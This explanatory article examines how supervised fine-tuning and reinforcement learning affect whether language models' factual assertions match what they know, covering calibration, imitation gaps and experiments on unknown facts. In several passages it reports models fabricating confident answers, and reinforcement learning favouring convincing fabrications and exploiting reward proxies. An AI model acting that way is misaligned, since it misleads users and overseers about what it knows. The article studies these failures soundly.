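# Can fine-tuning make a language model's assertions track what it actually knows?

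## What it means for an assertion to track knowledge

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and then adapt it to answer questions, as they did for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models answer most everyday factual questions correctly, but they also make false statements in the same fluent, assured tone, and a reader often cannot tell which are false from the text alone. Such statements are usually called "hallucinations", but researchers use the word loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The narrower term "fabrication" means a false statement, asserted as fact, about something the model does not know.

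In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A model without this fact can do roughly three things. It can state a date flatly, as DeepSeek-V3 did, mark a guess as a guess ("perhaps in autumn, but I am not sure"), or answer "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. Only the flat date gives the reader no reason to check. Later models have the same problem. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model what "PGGB" stands for, and each invented a different expansion.

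### How a model comes to answer questions

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model text and adjusts its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. The result, called a base model, assigns a probability to any continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and it generates text by sampling from those probabilities. Nothing in pretraining labels sentences as true or false. A model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a birthday that way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares this to image classifiers, which can learn to tell cats from dogs but can't learn to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph. Kalai and colleagues derived a lower bound on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the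 training text appear there exactly once, a well-fitted base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, even when the text contains no errors.

A base model may continue a question with an answer or with more questions, depending on what such documents usually look like. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to answer. People, or another model, write demonstrations that pair prompts with answers, and the developer trains the model to reproduce each answer when given its prompt. The training objective is the same as in pretraining, applied to the answer. If a demonstration answers "When was this person born?" with "12 May 1931", training raises the probability of that date after that question. If it answers with "I don't know", training raises the probability of those words instead. Both happen whether or not the base model could have produced the date.

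In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, which are scored by a human rater, by another model or by comparison with a reference answer. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, ran a small version of this on trivia questions with the open-weight model Qwen3-14B. The model generated eight responses to each question. A program checked them against the reference answer and gave a positive reward for a right answer, a negative one for a wrong answer and zero for an abstention. Training then made a response more likely if it had scored above the group's average and less likely if it had scored below. The feedback therefore depends on what the model itself produced, unlike in SFT on other people's answers, but how useful it is depends on the reward.

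### What a model can be said to know

Researchers can't directly look up whether a language model contains a fact such as someone's birthday, so they ask it questions and examine the answers. Early work often used a single fill-in sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is ___", but rewording the sentence can change the answer. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes this sentence with "Berlin" but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called ___" with "Hamburg". *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) had already introduced a set of 328 paraphrases to test for this, and the models of the time were not reliably consistent.

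One right answer is weak evidence that a model knows a fact, so current tests use many. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set a strict standard. They wrote four questions for each fact, two in each direction (for example, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"), and sampled eight responses to each question. They count a model as knowing the fact if more than half of its gradable responses to every question are right. Kim and colleagues are much more lenient. They treat knowledge as accessible if any rewording, instruction or sampling setting recovers the right answer without adding a hint.

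The choice between these standards matters. Calderon and colleagues also found that the leading models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could supply 95–98% of facts when given the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing words. Yet these models failed the four-question test on 25–33% of facts when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. Much of what looks like missing knowledge is thus knowledge the model can reach only under some conditions. Testing a fact with an additional wording can only turn it from unknown to known under the lenient standard, and from known to unknown under the strict one. In practice, the lenient labels stabilize at about ten paraphrases.

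A known fact, then, is one that the base model produces when asked repeatedly and in several ways. This definition estimates knowledge from behaviour, using a chosen cut-off. Some researchers prefer finer divisions; *When to Trust Context* (2025) uses four grades. The definition also doesn't address whether language models can really know things. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists on that question and found them divided, partly because they held different definitions of knowledge.

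Knowing in this sense is different from happening to be right or having a firm answer. A model that picks birthdays at random will be right about once in 365 tries, but it does not know the birthday. Suppose a model answers "Hamburg" to every wording of the question about Germany's capital. On the simplest definition that Fierro and colleagues discuss, it believes that Hamburg is the capital, because it gives that answer high confidence relative to the alternatives. But it does not know this, because the answer is false.

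A model's assertions track its knowledge to the extent that it states the facts it knows without hedging, and hedges or abstains on the rest. It can fail by fabricating an answer, or by declining a question it would have answered correctly nine times in ten. The Hamburg case, where the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, is harder. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls such errors "honest mistakes" and argues that only more knowledge can fix them. That seems right, at least when the model's answers never vary, because they then show no uncertainty for it to report.

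### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model gets N questions, answers C of them correctly and E wrongly, and abstains on the rest. Its accuracy is C/N. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is (C + E)/N. Its error rate among answered questions is E/(C + E). Accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. The older model was more accurate, but it was wrong on 79% of the questions it answered, compared with 57% for GPT-5-mini.

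The same experiment suggests that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When told that only right answers counted and that it should guess, the model answered nearly everything, and its accuracy rose to 21.8% while its errors rose to 76.7%. By subtraction, only about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had given without that instruction.

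A model either abstains or answers, but a graded signal is often more useful. A model's confidence can be read from its token probabilities, which users normally don't see, or from its words, either as a stated number ("I am 80% sure") or as hedging. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that these signals can conflict within one model. Either the token probabilities or the stated number may be sound when the other is not.

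A confidence score from any source can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the score matches the frequency of correct answers, so 70% of the answers a model gives at 70% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) explains that psychologists judge people's confidence in their own answers in the same two ways.

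The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer from the model has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model does best on average by reporting its true probability. This takes one line to check. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q, the expected score is

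$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term is fixed once the model has chosen an answer, and the other term has its minimum, zero, when q equals p.

Two imaginary models each answer the same ten questions and get six right. The constant model gives 60% as its confidence in every answer. The overconfident model gives 100% for its six right answers and 80% for its four wrong ones.

| | Constant model | Overconfident model |
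|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 60% | 92% |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.256 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

The constant model is perfectly calibrated, because it gives every answer 60% confidence and six of the ten are right, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell which six. All 24 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. The overconfident model's confidence is far too high, including 80% on each of its four wrong answers. Yet in all 24 pairings it gives the right answer higher confidence than the wrong one, so a user who shows only the answers above 90% gets six answers with no errors. With the constant model, any cut-off shows either all ten answers, including the four wrong ones, or none.

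The constant model has a slightly better Brier score, but the overconfident model is easier to repair. Someone who noticed that its 80% answers always fail could relabel 80% as 0%, and its Brier score would drop to zero. No relabelling improves the constant model, because 60% is already the best single number for a mixture of six right answers and four wrong ones. Poor calibration is often easy to fix by relabelling the model's stated confidence, but fixing poor discrimination requires a signal that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

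Real models behave this way too. Terven and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to judge its own trivia answers as true or false, used the probabilities as confidence scores, and corrected those scores with a simple curve fitted on separate questions. The correction improved the Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189 but left AUROC at 0.779, because it did not change how the scores ranked the answers.

An AUROC of 0.779 is less good than it sounds if the aim is to remove errors by abstaining. Yona and colleagues report that published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, and found that reducing errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at about 0.95. These figures come from one simulated distribution of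 confidence, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight, but losses this large are hard to dismiss.

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors, and its error rate among answered questions is undefined. Such a model is useless, but it is a hard baseline to beat. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with scoring rules, stated in the prompt, under which one error cancelled out either three or nine right answers. All four models scored below zero at both penalties, whereas a model that always abstained would have scored zero. So a reduction in fabrication shows little about a training method unless we also know how many right answers the model gave up.

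This leaves two questions about fine-tuning. Does imitating answers from writers whose knowledge differs from the model's break the link between what the model knows and what it asserts? What kind of training could restore that link, or create it if it never existed?

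## Why imitating a better-informed writer could teach guessing

People who write demonstrations for SFT usually know the answers or look them up, but the model may know neither the answer nor where to find it. Researchers had described this mismatch by 2021, and it became widely known in 2023 through a talk at Berkeley by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The technology news site The Decoder reported his examples. Suppose the training data pair the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already knows this fact from pretraining, so it learns only the behaviour of answering with what it knows. Now suppose the data also include a question about the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model has never seen the answer, "Solo". The demonstration is correct, but it trains the model to produce a title it doesn't know.

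In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) described two possible outcomes in the second case. The model may memorise that one answer, which is harmless but of little use, because fine-tuning is meant to improve answers to questions outside the training data. Or it may generalise, and learn to make things up. Goldberg applied this only to questions that a model must answer from memory. When the task is to summarise a supplied text, the writer and the model work from the same text.

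### Guessing the hidden fact

Call the fact that the writer knows and the model lacks h. Over many demonstrations, the best imitation the model can achieve is

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_h P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, h)\,P(h \mid \text{question})$$

The first factor is the probability that a writer who knows h would give this answer. The second is the probability of h given everything the model has to go on. We can draw an answer from this distribution by picking a value of h at random according to the second factor, then writing what a writer who had seen that value would write. So a perfect imitator behaves as if it guessed the fact and then wrote as though it had looked it up. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, used the same equivalence for agents that copy an expert's actions.

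Suppose a model is trained to imitate writers who know a woman's birth year and always state it without hedging. Given what the model knows, the probability is 40% for 1931 and 30% each for 1932 and 1933. The best imitator gives those same probabilities to the three sentences stating those years and zero to "I don't know", because no writer wrote that. It therefore never expresses doubt, even though it is right only 34% of the time if it samples its answer (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34) and 40% of the time if it always picks the most likely year.

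The training objective favours this. SFT minimises only the loss, which for each question is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the demonstrated answer. The imitator's loss averages 1.09. If a more candid model moved half of its probability to "I don't know" and kept the ratios between the three years the same, the probability of each year would halve, and the average loss would rise by ln 2, or 0.69, to 1.78.

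Yet the imitator's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. When it gives a year a 40% probability, that year is right 40% of the time. Someone who asked it the same question fifty times and counted the answers would get a good estimate of its uncertainty. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) did roughly this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and comparing the share of the largest group with how often it was right. Nearly all the base models they tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, and a version of Mistral-7B trained with SFT alone was roughly calibrated too. But a user who asks once sees a single sentence with no sign of uncertainty. The usual complaint that imitation makes models "miscalibrated" is therefore true of what they write, but not necessarily of the probabilities behind it.

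### Writers who know different things

Real demonstrations come from many people. Suppose half the writers know a person's birth year and state it, the other half write "I don't know", and the prompt doesn't show which kind of writer is answering. The best imitator then writes "I don't know" half the time, whether or not it knows the year.

| | Abstains | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows the year | 50% | 50% | 0% |
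| Model is split 40/30/30 | 50% | 17% | 33% |

The abstentions carry no information about the model, even though they look like modesty. Identifying the writers doesn't solve this either. *REALM* (2026) estimates each annotator's expertise from the annotator's identity, so that training can rely less on weaker annotators. That helps when weak annotators make random errors, but here it would favour the writers who know the answer, so the model would make more unhedged guesses.

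Writers know less about hard questions and hedge more on them, and a model can learn to hedge on questions of that kind. This would be useful if people and models found the same questions hard, but they only sometimes do. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared human measures of difficulty with difficulty estimated from language models' results, and found little or no positive correlation on most datasets. The match was better in *The Shared Word* (2026), which tested models on Dutch word puzzles. Aya Expanse 32B, an open-weight model, solved 17.8% of the puzzles that all three human judgments had missed, and 46.8% of those that all three had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that the humans had missed, so if it had learned to hedge like those people, it would have hedged on puzzles it mostly solves.

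Neither test concerns memory for facts, where human and model knowledge probably match more closely, because an obscure person is obscure to nearly everyone. The match is still imperfect, since a model has read far more than any writer, and a specialist knows things that hardly appear in print. A model that hedged on obscure topics would separate what it knows from what it doesn't better than chance, even if its hedging had no link to what that particular model knows.

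### When the model knows more than the writer

Imitating a less-informed writer can have the opposite effect. If the writer doesn't know the birth year and writes "I don't know", a model that does know it learns to withhold it. The Decoder reports that Schulman made a similar point, that wrong answers in the training data can teach a model to withhold what it knows.

The writer and the model can also differ in skill. If the writer is slow at mental arithmetic and uses a calculator for every multiplication, a model that is better at arithmetic will copy the needless calls. A weaker model that imitates a quick writer will seldom use the calculator and will get its sums wrong. Similarly, a writer who already knows the background asks the user few questions, so the model also asks few and fills the gaps with guesses. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes this problem for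 agents in general, where an expert who already has the information never demonstrates how to look for it, so the imitator never learns to.

Withholding is usually less dangerous than fabrication, though it wastes effort and can lead developers to underestimate a model. The same model can have both faults, because the writer it imitates may know more than it does about one subject and less about another. Goldberg expected both from fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's output, which was then popular. The imitating model would make up answers when only ChatGPT knew the facts, and would decline questions that it could answer but ChatGPT could not.

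### The same problem in robotics

Robotics researchers often train a robot to copy a planner that can see the whole map, while the robot sees only what is near it. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved that the best imitator then averages the teacher's actions over all the situations that look the same to the imitator. Their clearest example has four doors. Opening the first takes a long code and earns 1 point. Of the other three, one earns 2 points and two lose 2 points each, and their positions change every round. The teacher knows which door earns 2 points and opens it immediately. The imitator can't tell the three doors apart, so it learns to choose among them at random, for an average of −0.67. It would do better to work out the code, but the teacher never demonstrates that because it always knows a better door. In question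 answering, the equivalent of the first door is "I don't know", a safe option that a well-informed writer never has to use.

Even a teacher that always succeeds can teach a student nothing. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a model that must write a row of identical binary digits. The teacher is given a random digit that the student can't see, and repeats it. The student trains on rows it generated itself, where the earlier digits give no clue to the hidden one. At every step, its closest match to the teacher is a coin flip, which is what it was already doing. With ten digits, it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts, both before and after training.

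The gap closes when the teacher's action doesn't depend on anything that only the teacher can see, a condition that *RAIL* (2026) states formally. For SFT, this means that either writers answer only from what the model also knows, or the prompt contains everything they used. The second option is hard because people rely on a great deal that they never write down. Nothing alerts them to an omission, because the model fills it in as fluently as it writes everything else.

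Ortega and colleagues were mainly concerned with what happens after the guess. In the birth-year example, the model gave 1932 a probability of 30%. Every writer in the training data who wrote "1932" was right, so if the model writes "1932" and then treats its own text as it would a writer's, the probability of 1932 jumps from 30% to 100%. Asked next how old the woman was in 1950, it answers 18 with certainty. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion, because the model has taken its own action as evidence about the world.

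They demonstrated the effect with five levers, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An imitator copied an expert who usually pulled the best lever. In one run, the imitator pulled the same wrong lever nineteen times out of twenty, though it was rewarded only five times. When the calculation counted only the payouts as evidence, and not the imitator's own choices, the imitator settled mostly on the best lever in all three runs shown. They expect the effect to be small in language models when the conversation reveals the hidden information, and large when the conversation is ambiguous and the model has no way to find out more.

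Training on the imitator's own behaviour can correct this. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2022) compared imitators that learned from recorded demonstrations with imitators that learned while acting. In some settings, those trained on recordings stuck with their initial random choice and were still right only 20% of the time after 2,000 steps. Those that learned while acting matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. But this works because the imitator can discover the hidden fact from feedback. A model answering a single question about a birthday gets no such feedback, so if the writer still supplies the true year as the correction, the model's first answer remains a guess.

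### What the mathematics leaves open

Goldberg wrote that the core argument "provably holds", which is true of part of it. The averaging result follows if training finds the best possible imitator, the model can represent any response to its input, and the model can't tell some situations apart. Birthdays differ from doors on the last condition, because the good door moves every round but a named person's birth year is always the same. A large enough network that trains on the question can therefore get a lower loss by storing the year than by guessing it.

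So the proof doesn't settle what a network learns from demonstrations of unknown facts. The argument assumes that the network fits some of these demonstrations through a general habit, such as writing a plausible year, and then applies that habit to questions outside the training set. This is believable, since the habit is available from the start and storing each fact takes repeated training. But this assumption about how networks generalise needs to be tested with experiments.

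A commenter on Goldberg's note made a version of this objection. Schulman describes fine-tuning as learning a small function that reads from a fixed store of facts, which the commenter thought fit only training that changes the last few layers. Developers often update the whole network, and then fine-tuning can add the missing fact just as pretraining does. This is a fair point about the training questions themselves, but it is weaker as a defence of SFT, because pretraining also consists of imitating writers who know more than the model, and base models do make up birthdays. If anything, this suggests that SFT doesn't need to teach guessing from scratch and may only strengthen an existing habit.

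Another reader pointed to results for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Its SFT versions hallucinated less than both the base models and the versions with further RL. But those results measured invented details in tasks such as summarisation, where the source text is in the prompt, and Goldberg had explicitly excluded such tasks. The reader was right that the note included no experiment of its own.

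Three testable predictions follow from the argument. First, replacing known facts in the demonstrations with an equal number of unknown ones should make the model fabricate more on other questions. Later experiments tested this directly. Second, if two base models train on the same demonstrations, the one that lacks more of the facts should fabricate more. Schulman predicted this for small models that imitate ChatGPT. Third, replacing unhedged answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" should reduce fabrication, but only if the replaced answers are the ones that particular model lacks.

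A related prediction is that a better-informed teacher passes on less doubt. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, tested this in mathematics, with the same 7-billion-parameter model as teacher and student. When the teacher worked unaided, its solutions contained an average of 182.5 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". When it was given a full worked solution, the average fell to 8.8. They then fine-tuned the model on either 800 correct unaided solutions or 800 correct informed ones, and tested it on AIME24, a set of competition problems. Its score fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided solutions, and to 20.2% after training on the informed ones.

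The informed solutions were also about six times shorter, so the missing doubt may not explain the whole drop. To test the effect of doubt separately from length, Kim and colleagues ran ordinary RL with a penalty on the doubting words alone. Scores fell again, but by less. The effect also depends on the model and the task. Training with an informed teacher improved results in chemistry, where the problems came in only six main types. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that the same information can harm models that reason at length and help ordinary instruction-tuned ones. Overall, these results are decent evidence that a model can learn unfounded confidence from a teacher whose confidence was justified. However, they concern reasoning, and the same may not happen with facts.

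### Why reinforcement learning looked like the remedy

RL scores the model's own answers, so what the writer knew matters much less. A made-up birth year is usually wrong and scores badly. Under a suitable reward, a model that is consistently overconfident or underconfident scores lower than one whose confidence matches what it knows. Imitation doesn't reward that match, so Schulman proposed using demonstrations to teach the model how to express uncertainty, question a false premise or admit a mistake, and RL to teach it when to do so.

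Goldberg agreed that RL needs this preparation, because a model that never writes "I don't know" is never rewarded for it. This problem can be serious, as in the four-door example. Weihs and colleagues point out that an agent that imitates the teacher and then trains on rewards does worse there than one that never imitated, because it must unlearn its habit of opening random doors and then hit on the long code by chance. A language model can learn to write "I don't know" more easily, since the phrase is short and a few demonstrations are enough. Goldberg worried that the model would then overuse it.

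Whether any of this works depends on the reward. Suppose the model with the 40/30/30 split gets one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. Answering "1931" scores 0.4 points on average and abstaining scores zero, so training pushes the probability of "1931" towards 100%. Accuracy rises from 34% to 40%, but the model still never expresses doubt, and the probability it gives "1931" no longer matches the 40% chance that the answer is right.

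Something like this does seem to happen. Nakkiran and colleagues found many instruction-tuned models overconfident, including the version of Mistral-7B that had gone through preference training after SFT. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue that RL concentrates probability on whatever earns slightly more reward, while SFT keeps it close to the frequencies in the data. In their experiments on a small Qwen model, further SFT cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.163 to 0.034, and RL made confidence less reliable. For the open-ended questions, however, their SFT used the model's own correct answers, so this result doesn't support copying better-informed writers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found instruction-tuned models significantly worse calibrated than base models when asked how sure they were, so stated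 confidence also gets worse at some stage after pretraining.

A reward that ranks abstention above a wrong answer would remove the incentive to guess in this example, but someone still has to determine which answers are wrong. Early versions of the argument for RL already included the warning that a reward, whether written by hand or learned from human ratings, is only a stand-in for what developers want. A model can learn to exploit the difference in ways that are harder to foresee than overconfidence. The Decoder's report shows that Schulman had similar concerns. OpenAI's reward model at the time predicted which of two answers a person would prefer, but not how much better or more accurate it was. Raters often lacked the information to check a claim, so they rewarded "what's convincing, what sounds right", and a confident fabrication can easily sound more convincing than an honest "I don't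 know". Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, later described the whole method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

Developers commonly limit such exploitation by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point, which is usually the imitator. The standard penalty treats replacing an unhedged guess with "I don't know" like any other shift of the same size in the probabilities, so a penalty strong enough to prevent exploitation may also preserve the guessing. A 2021 proposal was to penalise changes in expressed confidence lightly and all other changes heavily, but it didn't include a method for telling them apart.

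## What happens when training answers contain facts the model lacks

Two research groups tested the argument. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the share of unknown facts in a model's training answers and measured how well it then answered other questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, varied the answers attached to unfamiliar training questions and examined how the model responded to new questions it couldn't answer. Both studies partly support the argument, but only Kang's deals mainly with whether a model admits ignorance, while Gekhman's main experiment concerns the loss of answers the model once had.

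### Sorting facts by how often the model produces them

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, on EntityQuestions, a set of short questions generated from a database of facts, such as "Where is Paris located?" with the answer "France". They trained on twelve types of question, including birthplaces, spouses and record labels, and kept seven other types for a separate test. No person, place or thing appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the model couldn't pick up a test answer during fine-tuning. All the facts were real. Gekhman and colleagues decided against inventing any because a model that learns that Barack Obama was born in London is probably overwriting a fact it already has rather than learning a new one.

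To find out what the base model knew, the researchers asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same type. For every prompt, they collected one greedy answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories.

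| Category | Definition | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right, but not all | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
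| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

This standard is lenient, since one right answer in 170 counts as some degree of knowledge. Some WeaklyKnown facts are probably lucky guesses, because a model that names occupations 160 times will eventually say "journalist" by chance. The Unknown category is more reliable. Accuracy on Unknown test questions never rose above 3.2%, whatever data the models were trained on. The grading program accepted only exact matches, which could make some facts look unknown when the model had worded the answer differently. But when Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 rejected answers by hand, 90 were wrong.

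### Slow learning and late damage

In the main experiment, Gekhman and colleagues kept the training set at 6,142 examples and varied the share of Unknown facts from none to all. They evaluated each model at the early stop, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes through the data. They evaluated it again after 50 passes, when it could reproduce every training answer.

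The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than Known ones (those in the other three categories). At the early stopping point, it reproduced most of the Known training answers but only a small share of the Unknown ones. Test accuracy fell as the share of Unknown facts in the training data rose, however long training lasted.

That drop could come from the added Unknown facts or from having fewer Known ones, since the training set's size was fixed. To separate the two causes, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples from each training set and trained on what was left. At the early stop, this made almost no difference, so the Unknown examples had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, models trained with the Unknown examples were clearly worse than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts. Fifty passes on Known facts alone did very little damage,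 so long training by itself wasn't the cause.

They summarised the pattern with a linear regression:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here k is the number of Known examples that the model has learned to reproduce, divided by the size of the whole training set, and u is the same fraction for Unknown examples. If half the training set is Known and half is Unknown, u rises from 0 to 0.5 as the model goes from reproducing none of the Unknown answers to reproducing all of them, and the equation predicts a 4.15-point drop in accuracy. The measured accuracy for this mixture fell 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 passes.

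The equation explains 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86), although many of the data points come from successive passes of the same training runs, so they aren't independent. The result also held when the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, was ten times higher or lower.

The damage spread to the seven question types that the model had never trained on, such as who wrote a book or founded a company. Accuracy on these fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the trained types, and the regression coefficients were smaller (+3.2 and −3.0). Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learned a general behaviour of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. That would explain the spread, but so would damage to the stored facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the loss on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages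 Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), and they attribute it mainly to interference between similar facts.

### The best-known facts are not the best training data

In another experiment, Gekhman and colleagues trained each model on a single category, again with 6,142 examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training facts | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown test questions, early stop | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 passes |
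|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The overall figures look low partly because a third of the test questions were Unknown, and no model could answer many of those correctly. The base model had answered every HighlyKnown question correctly under all ten prompts, but after 50 passes on Unknown facts it answered only 55.8% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly (bottom right). Training on WeaklyKnown facts also did considerable damage, so a fact can be a risky training example even if the model partly knows it.

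The second row is surprising because MaybeKnown training gave higher overall accuracy than HighlyKnown training. If the harm comes from training on facts the model lacks, the facts it knows best should be the safest demonstrations, and HighlyKnown training did do the least damage over 50 passes. Most of the gain from MaybeKnown training came on MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy at the early stop was 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after HighlyKnown training. These questions make up about a quarter of the test, so they account for roughly 2.5 points of the 3.1-point overall gain.

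HighlyKnown examples may leave little to improve because the model already ranks the right answer first, while MaybeKnown examples may train it to produce facts that it would otherwise produce only under some prompts. A developer who kept only the safest examples, the HighlyKnown ones, would therefore lose some of the benefit of fine-tuning.

### What the lost accuracy measures

Gekhman and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if the base model knew the fact and the fine-tuned model gets it wrong. Saying "I don't know" was never a realistic option for the models in their main experiment. Every demonstration contained an answer, and the model trained on the half-and-half mixture answered every test question. The experiment therefore shows that Unknown facts can make a model worse at questions it used to answer correctly, but not that they teach a model to answer when it would otherwise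 have said "I don't know".

A smaller experiment did give the model a way out. Gekhman and colleagues took the half-and-half mixture and replaced the answers to the Unknown questions with "I don't know". At the early stop, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It's easier to see the trade by converting these figures to shares of all questions:

| Training answers to Unknown questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
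|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The change removed about 60% of the errors, but also about one in six of the right answers. The model answered 58.7% of the test questions. Only 33% were Unknown, so it declined at least 8% of all questions even though the base model had sometimes answered them correctly. The new answers also limited the harm from long training. After 50 passes, the model still answered 55.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on those was still 61.8%.

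### Newer models and shorter training

Stopping early kept the damage small in these experiments, and fifty passes is far more training than usual. But Gekhman and colleagues noted that they had tested only one model, and that early stopping may work less well when a training set mixes many tasks with different best stopping points. Later experiments found substantial damage after much shorter training.

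Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, used the same question set with five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They sorted facts into five groups by how often the base model completed them correctly, then trained on 1,920 facts from one group in a single pass. Llama 3 8B answered 93.2% of the best-known test questions correctly after training on the facts it knew best, but 83.5% after training on facts it had never completed correctly. The drop was larger for the 70-billion-parameter model, from 89.8% to 72.1%. On question types outside the training data, the larger model lost slightly less than the smaller one.

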